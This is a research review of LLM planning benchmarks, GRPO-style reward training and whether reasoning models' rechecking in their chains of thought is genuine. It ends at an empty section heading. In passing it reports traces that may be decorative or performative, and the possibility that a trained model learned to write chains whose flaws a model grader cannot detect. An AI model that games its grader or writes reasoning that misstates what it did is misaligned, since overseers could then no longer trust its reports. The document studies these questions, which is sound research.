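PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems became so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files and had no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. An obfuscated version replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

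| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved more standard tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Its score fell only 6% when the names were random, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for R1. The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for models like this. Their strengths are uneven, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, five more than Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also ran on a single processor core with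 a limit of 30 minutes per task, and used far less energy than the models.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested later models on PlanBench. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-5.4 solved 33% of problems and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. These figures are weaker evidence than those of Corrêa and colleagues because each comes from three runs on 50 problems, and the grader was another language model, GPT-5-mini, which compared each plan with a reference answer. It could have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference, or accepted invalid ones. GPT-5.4's settings may also have lowered its score, since it scored only 5% on a trip-planning test where Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%.

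### Whether better planners still need a checker

The results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that external tools are becoming less necessary. La Malfa and colleagues also built a system in which the language model writes the PDDL files, a conventional planner finds the plan, and the model repairs the files if something goes wrong. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with or without it. A conventional planner returns only plans that are valid for the files it receives, so Gemini's remaining failures with the system must have come from elsewhere, such as mistakes in the files, the translation back into English, or the grading.

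But users can't tell from a high average which plans are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. When a conventional planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks fine and doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that failed VAL, so their method was in effect one round of LLM-Modulo. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that high accuracy isn't enough for safety-critical uses, and the newer scores are not evidence against this.

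These two readings are compatible. A better generator needs fewer rounds and less feedback, so most of the loop may become unnecessary. The final check remains worthwhile wherever a task model already exists, because running VAL takes very little compute compared with producing the plan. It is harder to decide whether to write a task model just for the check. If 97% of plans are right, writing one probably isn't worth it for a holiday itinerary, but it could be for a factory where one bad plan damages the machinery.

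### A verifier's signal absorbed in training

Kambhampati's group has changed its explanation of what the models do more than its advice on using them. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues called reasoning models better generators but still recommended putting them inside the loop. They trace the improvement to training methods such as RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers. They describe this as "partially compiling the verifier signal into the generator" and as running LLM-Modulo at training time. The trained model then gets more answers right on its first try, without an external program checking them.

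On this account, a base model must already produce a correct answer occasionally, or the verifier has nothing to reward. Accuracy should also fall on problems much larger than those in training, unless developers repeat the training process on larger problems. This is consistent with o1-preview's results on Blocksworld, where its score fell from 97.8% to 23.6% as the problems grew.

Kambhampati also doubts that the chain of thought records real reasoning. He calls such text "mumblings", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The article also describes a 2025 study from his lab in which replacing a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task.

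The results of Corrêa and colleagues cast doubt on one part of this account, the suggestion that training turns reasoning into retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains, and never in the other four. Recognising a puzzle could have let it draw on remembered examples. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger where it recognised nothing.

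This doesn't refute the account, because a model could also retrieve a general procedure and apply it to a puzzle it has never seen. But if "retrieval" includes carrying out a procedure correctly over hundreds of steps, it is hard to say how retrieval differs from reasoning. The prediction about problem size is more testable in principle, but outsiders don't know which problem sizes Google used in training.

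Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines*, responding to a different paper, argues that individual failures cannot prove that models don't reason. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites o1's trouble with large or unsolvable problems as proof that it only retrieves. It is a weaker objection to using an external checker, because the case for one requires only that the models sometimes fail.

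Even if this account is right, a model that has absorbed a verifier's signal may still be unable to verify solutions itself. When the names in Blocksworld problems were replaced with random ones, o1-preview solved 37% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none. But its claims that a problem was unsolvable were too unreliable to be of much use.

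## What rewards for correct answers teach about checking

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that training moves a verifier's signal into the generator. If so, what a model learns about checking depends on how training uses that signal. In RLVR, the signal is usually just a score for the final answer.

### Scoring a group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with a widely used method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is then its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

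advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and chains with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a chain gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. GRPO limits how far one step can change the probabilities, and DeepSeek also applied a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

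The advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. If seven of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every answer's reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek first turned a base model into R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, using only this method and no worked examples. The model generated 16 answers per question over 10,400 training steps. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

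### Why an accurate verdict earns nothing by itself

The advantage applies to the whole chain, including any checks the model writes. The table lists six ways a check can turn out, with the advantages from the group of eight above.

| First attempt | What happens at the check | Final answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The model finds the error and fixes it | Correct | +1.73 |
| Correct | The model approves it | Correct | +1.73 |
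| Correct | The model raises a false alarm, then returns to the same answer | Correct | +1.73 |
| Wrong | The model declares it verified | Wrong | −0.58 |
| Wrong | The model doubts it but finds nothing better | Wrong | −0.58 |
| Correct | The model raises a false alarm and changes the answer | Wrong | −0.58 |

A check that turns a wrong answer into a correct one raises the chain's advantage from −0.58 to +1.73, so training reinforces it. But a chain that ends in a wrong answer gets −0.58 whether the model marks the answer as verified or correctly flags it as doubtful. Each penalty makes the sampled wording less likely, yet because the penalty is the same for both verdicts, it favours neither over many samples. A false alarm also carries no penalty if the model returns to the correct answer.

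Accurate checks still lead to more reward on average, because catching an error can lead to a fix and a false alarm can ruin a correct answer. Answer rewards can therefore teach checking indirectly, but only as far as the model can act on what it finds. They don't teach checking on problems where the model could tell that its answer is wrong but can't find the right one, which are also the problems where a user most needs a warning.

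Standard RLVR also gives a model no practice at judging a finished answer in a separate pass. Developers can add a direct reward for these judgments, as Shao and colleagues did for proofs.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that answer rewards teach checking is a passage R1-Zero wrote partway through training. The model was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice, it broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. This is weak evidence that the model caught an error, because in the excerpt DeepSeek printed, the algebra before the interruption is correct, the restart begins by repeating it, and the text ends before the answer.

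DeepSeek also counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the spike.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had turned into R1-Zero. It was already writing things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and so were nearly all the other base models they tested. R1-Zero did this more often, but Liu and colleagues found that reflecting did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.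 (This doesn't show that reflection is useless, since a model may reflect more on the problems it finds hard.)

Liu and colleagues also found a reason unrelated to checking that responses grow longer. GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while a wrong response of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting longer and accuracy did not fall.

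*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed history of the word "wait" in reasoning models. It covers 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 cases, "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens, and similar phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. Models can therefore get much better at solving problems without this kind of visible rechecking. They may still recheck in plainer words, however. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself without sounding like a person having an insight.

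Most models that write "wait" learned to do so from training text. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. It wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first training stage, and 4 times after a second stage that included examples of step-by-step thinking. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.

Reinforcement learning also made "wait" a better sign of errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47% of the openings with a mistake and 20% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 25%. So answer rewards improved error detection here, though false alarms also rose slightly. One would expect this improvement when the model still has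 time to fix the mistakes it finds.

This result depends on the model and the training recipe. In versions of OLMo-3 that had first learned from complete reasoning traces, reinforcement learning barely changed how well such words tracked errors. Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to write "Wait" by training it on 512 solutions full of the word, then applied their own version of GRPO. The word vanished within 400 steps, while accuracy rose from 41% to 78%. Writing "Wait" probably didn't help that model solve problems, so the reward did not reinforce it.

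### Training only to solve or only to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran the most direct test of whether learning to solve problems teaches a model to judge solutions. They trained two copies each of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of eight for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy only for solving problems and the other only for judging its own solutions.

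The judging copy still wrote solutions to judge, but it received no reward for writing them. At each step, a program compared its solutions with the known answers and labelled them correct or incorrect. The researchers discarded malformed solutions and any question on which every attempt was wrong. They then picked equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so that always giving the same verdict would be right only half the time. The model judged each solution and received a reward if its verdict matched the label.

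After training, each copy judged solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The table shows each copy's accuracy at judging these solutions, with the change from before training in brackets. It also shows each copy's average accuracy and response length when solving problems from six benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained only to | Accuracy at judging | Accuracy at solving | Tokens per solution |
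|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | solve | 46.0% (+0.4) | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5 billion | judge | 62.3% (+16.7) | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | solve | 55.2% (−4.6) | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3 billion | judge | 65.7% (+5.9) | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | solve | 68.8% (+4.4) | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7 billion | judge | 69.5% (+5.0) | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models that get better at solving problems do not get correspondingly better at judging solutions. Results from the two smaller models clearly support this, but those from the 7-billion-parameter model do not, because training it only to solve improved its judging almost as much as training it only to judge. That could be the start of a trend in larger models or a quirk of one run, and three sizes are too few to tell. The models in this test also judged another model's solutions. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model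 judged its own, training it to solve did not improve its judging.

More surprisingly, models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained only to solve them. One likely reason is that judging an answer to a mathematics problem often means solving the problem again and comparing results. Training to judge would then include a good deal of practice at solving, whereas models trained only to solve get no practice at giving verdicts.

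Matching the copy trained to solve may also not have been very hard, at least at the smallest size. With a majority vote over several samples, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.2% for the copy trained to solve and 55.2% for the copy trained to judge. At 7 billion parameters, the two trained copies had similar averages, but the judging copy was 3.8 points ahead on MATH-500 and 6.4 points behind on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

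Chen and colleagues think the judging copies wrote shorter solutions because they had learned when a check was needed and skipped the rest. Or the solutions may have stayed short only because nothing in training rewarded longer ones.

To test whether the models could catch errors while working, the researchers collected partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into them. Each model had to continue from the faulty opening and reach the correct answer. The copy trained to judge did this much more often than the original model, and the copy trained to solve did it only slightly more often. A model could pass this test by ignoring the opening and starting over, but the copy trained to solve could have done that too.

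This seems to conflict with the OLMo-3 result, in which answer rewards made "wait" a much better sign of errors. The models' starting points may explain the difference. OLMo-3 had already learned from its training text to interrupt itself, and "wait" already followed errors more often than correct steps, so the reward could strengthen a useful behavior. Kou and colleagues found almost no use of "wait" in the Qwen2.5 base models they tested, so the reward may have had much less of this behavior to strengthen.

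The copies trained to judge could also use their verdicts to choose among their own samples, though the benefit was small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining the verdicts with a majority vote added 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and 3.4 points, or one problem, on the 2025 AIME. For the copy trained to solve, adding its verdicts lowered the score on two of the four benchmarks and raised it by only 0.2 points on a third.

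Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. Their best schedule alternated a few steps of solving with a round of judging the solutions the model had just written. Compared with training only to solve, this raised average solving accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% for the smallest model, from 28.5% to 29.4% for the middle one, and from 38.9% to 40.3% for the largest. These gains are modest, and training only to judge had brought the middle model to 29.5%. Mixing both rewards within each step did worse than alternating, and it lowered the average for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, to 37.2%.

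The experiments cover only mathematics and models far smaller than the leading ones. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for larger models or for tasks such as planning. They also note that training on verdicts takes extra computing power, and that they chose the schedules by hand.

### The case that answer rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only the final answer still improves the reasoning that leads to it. Their proof's main assumption is that correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer.

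Suppose a model writes 60 chains for a question. Ten have correct reasoning and reach the right answer. The other 50 have flawed reasoning, but five of those reach the right answer by luck. The overall accuracy is 25%, as in the group of eight, so a right answer again gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The correctly reasoned chains average +1.73, while the flawed ones average −0.35 because 45 of the 50 get −0.58. Flawed reasoning as a whole therefore becomes less likely, even though each lucky chain still gets the full +1.73.

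The same argument applies to checks that change the answer, because training will favour accurate checks if they lead to more right answers than inaccurate ones do. It doesn't apply when the model judges an answer it will give anyway, since that verdict doesn't affect whether the answer is right. So even if Wen and colleagues are right about reasoning, rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to admit that its answer is wrong.

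Wen and colleagues' experiments respond to an earlier finding about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem gives the right answer. When K is large, base models catch up with versions trained by RLVR. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Wen and colleagues reply that a base model given hundreds of attempts at an AIME problem will sometimes get the right number by bad reasoning. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-32B assumed that a rhombus was a square, misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, and still got the correct answer, 480.

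An alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Suppose two of eight attempts have the right answer, but only one of those also has a correct chain of thought. Four attempts picked at random include at least one right answer 79% of the time, but include the one with a correct chain of thought only 50% of the time.

On this measure, an RLVR-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than the original on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every K up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks. There was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, while the training had covered only mathematics with whole-number answers. RLVR on mathematics also gave no clear advantage at large K to a model that had already learned from R1's output. Similarly, Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement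 learning changed little in OLMo-3 after the model had learned from reasoning traces.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the 32-billion-parameter model's training and tracked the questions it fully learned to answer. After about 400 steps, nearly all its answers to these questions were correct, but for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct chains of thought. At that point every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the advantages are zero and training can no longer remove the remaining flaws.

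### Using a model to grade the chains

These results depend on deciding which chains are correct. Wen and colleagues used another language model for this, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters that graded each chain three times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three. If the grader's mistakes were independent, requiring all three would cut the share of bad chains it approves from, say, 30% to 2.7%. But the model may well make the same mistake each time it reads a chain, and in the worst case the share stays at 30%.

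The researchers also read some chains themselves, focusing on problems where a model had occasionally found the right answer but the grader had rejected every chain that led to it. They agreed that the errors the grader had identified were real. This is good evidence that the grader's rejections were sound, but much weaker evidence about how many flawed chains it approved.

A grader that was merely too lenient would raise both models' scores. To create the gap on the AIME problems, the grader would have to miss more flaws in the trained model's chains than in the base model's. That could happen if training made the chains clearer and more convincing without improving their correctness as much. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write chains in which this grader can't find an error.

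Kou and colleagues found a model grader that got a trend backwards, though on a different task. They measured how often OLMo-3 revised an earlier step, both before and after reinforcement learning. According to a panel of human experts, who labelled 60 sentences, the rate rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, although that model agreed with the experts fairly well on individual sentences. A second language model got the trend right.

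Some of the evidence from Wen and colleagues doesn't rely on the grader. They trained fresh copies of the base model on chains from different points in the RLVR run, and copies trained on later chains scored higher on the AIME. Copies trained on the final chains nearly matched the RLVR model. The later chains were better training material even when the grader had marked them as flawed, so they had improved in some way the grader did not detect.

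## Rechecking and backtracking inside the chain of thought

After writing "wait", a reasoning model may abandon its approach, recheck an answer, or only restate it. Suppose it has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. It might start multiplying sevens, then give up before reaching an answer and look for a pattern in the remainders of small powers instead. The remainders repeat every four powers, which gives an answer of 1. The model might then recheck this answer by replacing 7 with 2, which has the same remainder, and noting that 2⁴ = 16 leaves 1. Or it might only write, "Wait, so the remainder is 1." This doesn't verify the answer, but a program that counts words like "wait" can't distinguish it from a recheck.

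### What models do after reaching an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted how often reasoning models change an answer after reaching one. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. The largest model was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. More than half the chains came from the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which each model attempted 32 times.

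Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain and recorded every line that answered the problem or came within one trivial step of an answer. A program then marked these candidate answers as right or wrong. Four people reviewed 426 candidates from 100 chains and accepted about 94% of them. Using a different model or prompt for the extraction hardly changed the position of the first candidate.

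Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (Token counts in the appendix imply a share of 15% to 41%.) The extraction prompt called for every repetition of an answer, so the reflection counts include restatements as well as rechecks.

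Even a good checker would leave most answers alone, because most are right, so rare corrections don't show that rechecking is useless. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's chains contained about seven candidate answers each, which gives about 590 reflections per 100 chains. Only about eight of every 100 first answers were wrong. A perfect checker would have fixed those eight and confirmed everything else, so only 1.3% of its reflections would have been corrections.

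### How many wrong first answers the models fixed

A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to fix. Kang and colleagues list the accuracy of first and final answers, which is enough for an estimate:

share fixed = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100 − first accuracy)

Qwen3-8B's first answers were 81.2% correct on average and its final answers 84.7%, so it fixed a net 3.5 of the 18.8 wrong answers in every 100, or 19%. If it also changed some right answers to wrong ones, it must have fixed more than 19% of the wrong ones.

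| Model | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Share fixed, from the averages | Share fixed, MATH-500 | Share fixed, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
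| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |

By this estimate, models kept roughly four in five wrong first answers even in the best case. The false acceptance rate may be lower, because a model can judge its answer to be probably wrong and still keep it when it has no better one.

The averages combine benchmarks with very different results. Models fixed a third to two-thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500, but almost none on the 2024 AIME. Errors on easy problems may often be slips that rechecking can fix, while errors on hard ones may mean that the model doesn't know how to solve them. Most of the models also rechecked or restated their answers more often on MATH-500, where they had less need to.

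Formatting could account for some of the difference too. AIME answers are whole numbers, whereas a MATH-500 answer can be a fraction or a formula, so the extractor might record a right answer in a form that the marking program rejects. The model would then seem to fix the answer later just by writing it out properly. There is a hint of this in a separate test, in which Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer and had it write up the result. It scored 94.4% on MATH-500, above the 92.2% they had recorded for its first answers. (The program that stopped it may also have missed some first answers and caught later ones.)

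Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that R1 corrected a wrong answer it had already stated in only five cases, and these too were all corrections to the format. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fixed none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

With more guidance, the same models fixed 43 of 62 such answers. The researchers cut off each chain just after a wrong answer that R1 or QwQ had failed to correct, then added instructions and examples that encouraged the model to look for causes of failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the test didn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would have spoiled. Asking a model to look for causes of failure may also hint that its answer is wrong, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, leading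 prompts made models change many right answers to wrong ones.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also report that MiniMax-M2, a newer open model, monitors itself more effectively, so the results for R1 and QwQ may understate how well current models do this.

### Checks made before the first answer

Counting rechecks only after the first full answer leaves out most of the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 7,189 tokens before its first answer and 3,114 after it. If the model caught an error before its first answer, that would show up only as a better first answer.

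Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied whole chains from four open models. They used GPT-5 to pick out the steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning, which often made up a third or more of the chain. GPT-5 labelled each step as a rethink, which changes the strategy, or a recheck, which tests an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% found a mistake, a higher rate than Kang and colleagues found for reflections after a first answer. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues' count includes restatements.

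Long and colleagues then tested what rechecks contribute by blocking them. A small classifier detected each sentence that opened a recheck, and a program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Blocking every recheck shortened the chains by 11% to 13%. It lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Rechecks therefore improved accuracy, possibly by more than these figures suggest, because the models sometimes started checking again despite the inserted sentence.

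The evidence on abandoning a strategy is less encouraging, but it comes from weaker models. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. They then used GPT-4o to label more than a million of the models' chains of thought on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6% of the chains contained a change of strategy, and those chains were usually less accurate, though perhaps only because harder problems prompted more changes.

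The smallest model solved only 35% of MATH-500 even after training, so these results may not carry over to models like R1. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also reran the models with an added instruction to reconsider. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points when the model had been very uncertain. The models could apparently benefit from reconsidering, even though their unprompted changes of strategy seldom helped.

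### Training on chains with more rechecking

Training on long chains full of rechecking works well, which is odd if rechecking after an answer adds so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning on chains from R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the chains at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. After each cut, the original model wrote a closing answer so that the chain didn't end abruptly.

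They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest chains covered only 3,405 problems, while the set with the shortest covered 6,754. With Qwen3-8B's chains, training on chains cut at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and changes after the first answer for only 0.3. With R1's chains, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 1.15 came from later changes.

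Kang and colleagues suggest that the models got better at solving new problems because the longer chains showed them several ways of solving the same problem. The models could hardly have learned to correct errors from this experiment, because the training chains ended in a correct answer wherever they were cut, which left few, if any, wrong answers to correct.

In a second experiment, the researchers had two chains for each of about 6,000 problems, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of correcting chains in the training set from 0% to 100%, which made no clear difference. At every share, when a trained model gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Training on examples of correction was evidently not enough to make these models better at correcting their answers.

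Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of text after the first answer grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Better checking before the first answer could still explain part of the improvement in first answers.

### Whether a written check affects the answer

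Counting changes of answer doesn't reveal whether a model uses the checks it writes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by corrupting individual steps. They shifted the numbers in a step by up to 3, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

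score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that corrupting a check lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The check looks almost redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but it can support the answer when those steps are unreliable.

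Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result by redoing the algebra. Corrupting that check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than a billionth.

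A genuine check can still get a low score. If a model is already certain of a right answer, a check can't make it much more certain, and the model is right to ignore a corrupted check. The more worrying cases are those in which the earlier steps contained planted errors and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations in a way that tends to increase its attention to a step, which at best produced the right answer in about 51% of these cases. A model can therefore write a correct check that contains the information it needs and still fail to use it.

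*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) argues that much of what looks like checking is empty. It examined 1,704 steps that models wrote after settling on an answer, drawn from 314 solutions, and the answer never changed. Genuine checks would also change few answers if most were already right, as with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. But if a tenth of the 314 answers had been wrong, and the models had fixed them as often as in the table above, we would expect two to six changes. The result is some evidence against genuine checking, but it isn't strong.

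Models can also recover from an error without writing a check. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took correct solutions, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Like the test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, this one has models continue from faulty openings, but it separates open corrections from silent ones, in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. With its main prompt, the judging model found open corrections in 27% of continuations. Counts based on the written text would miss the silent ones.

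Corruption tests also have a weakness, because a model may copy the last answer it sees. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct its own correct chains with a wrong answer added at the end. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time. Corrupting a check that ends with an answer may therefore change the result even if the model didn't use the checking itself. This was a small model without reasoning training, and larger reasoning models may be less prone to copying.

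### First impressions and needless rechecks

Models sometimes keep rechecking a right answer because it conflicts with their first guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, elicited these guesses by having models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of problems, while its reasoned answers were right for 76.7%.

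The researchers then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. Chains were 21% to 43% longer in the half with more disagreement. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, because in a letter-counting task and a logic task, the models took about as long to reach their first answer whatever the level of disagreement. Most of the extra text came after that answer.

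Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output to see whether the guesses caused the rechecking. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it reached an answer. The model then wrote 31% to 53% less text after that point. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose slightly on the logic questions. The model also solved one more problem on the 2024 AIME and three more on the 2025 AIME, largely because it stopped getting stuck in repetition. But a model that can't see the question can't check whether it misread the question, so the shorter chains alone don't show that the first guess caused the rechecking.

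The other experiment is better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements about how many times a letter appears in certain words, then asked it to count those letters. Its chains were 28% longer after training on false statements, and 31% shorter after training on true ones, than after training on statements about other words. Changing the first impression therefore changed how much the model wrote, though only on a simple counting task.

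Rechecking a calculation that disagrees with a hunch makes sense if the hunch is usually right. On AIME problems the hunch is almost always wrong, so disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake in the calculation. This may partly explain why rechecking fixed so few wrong answers there.

### Stopping the chain early

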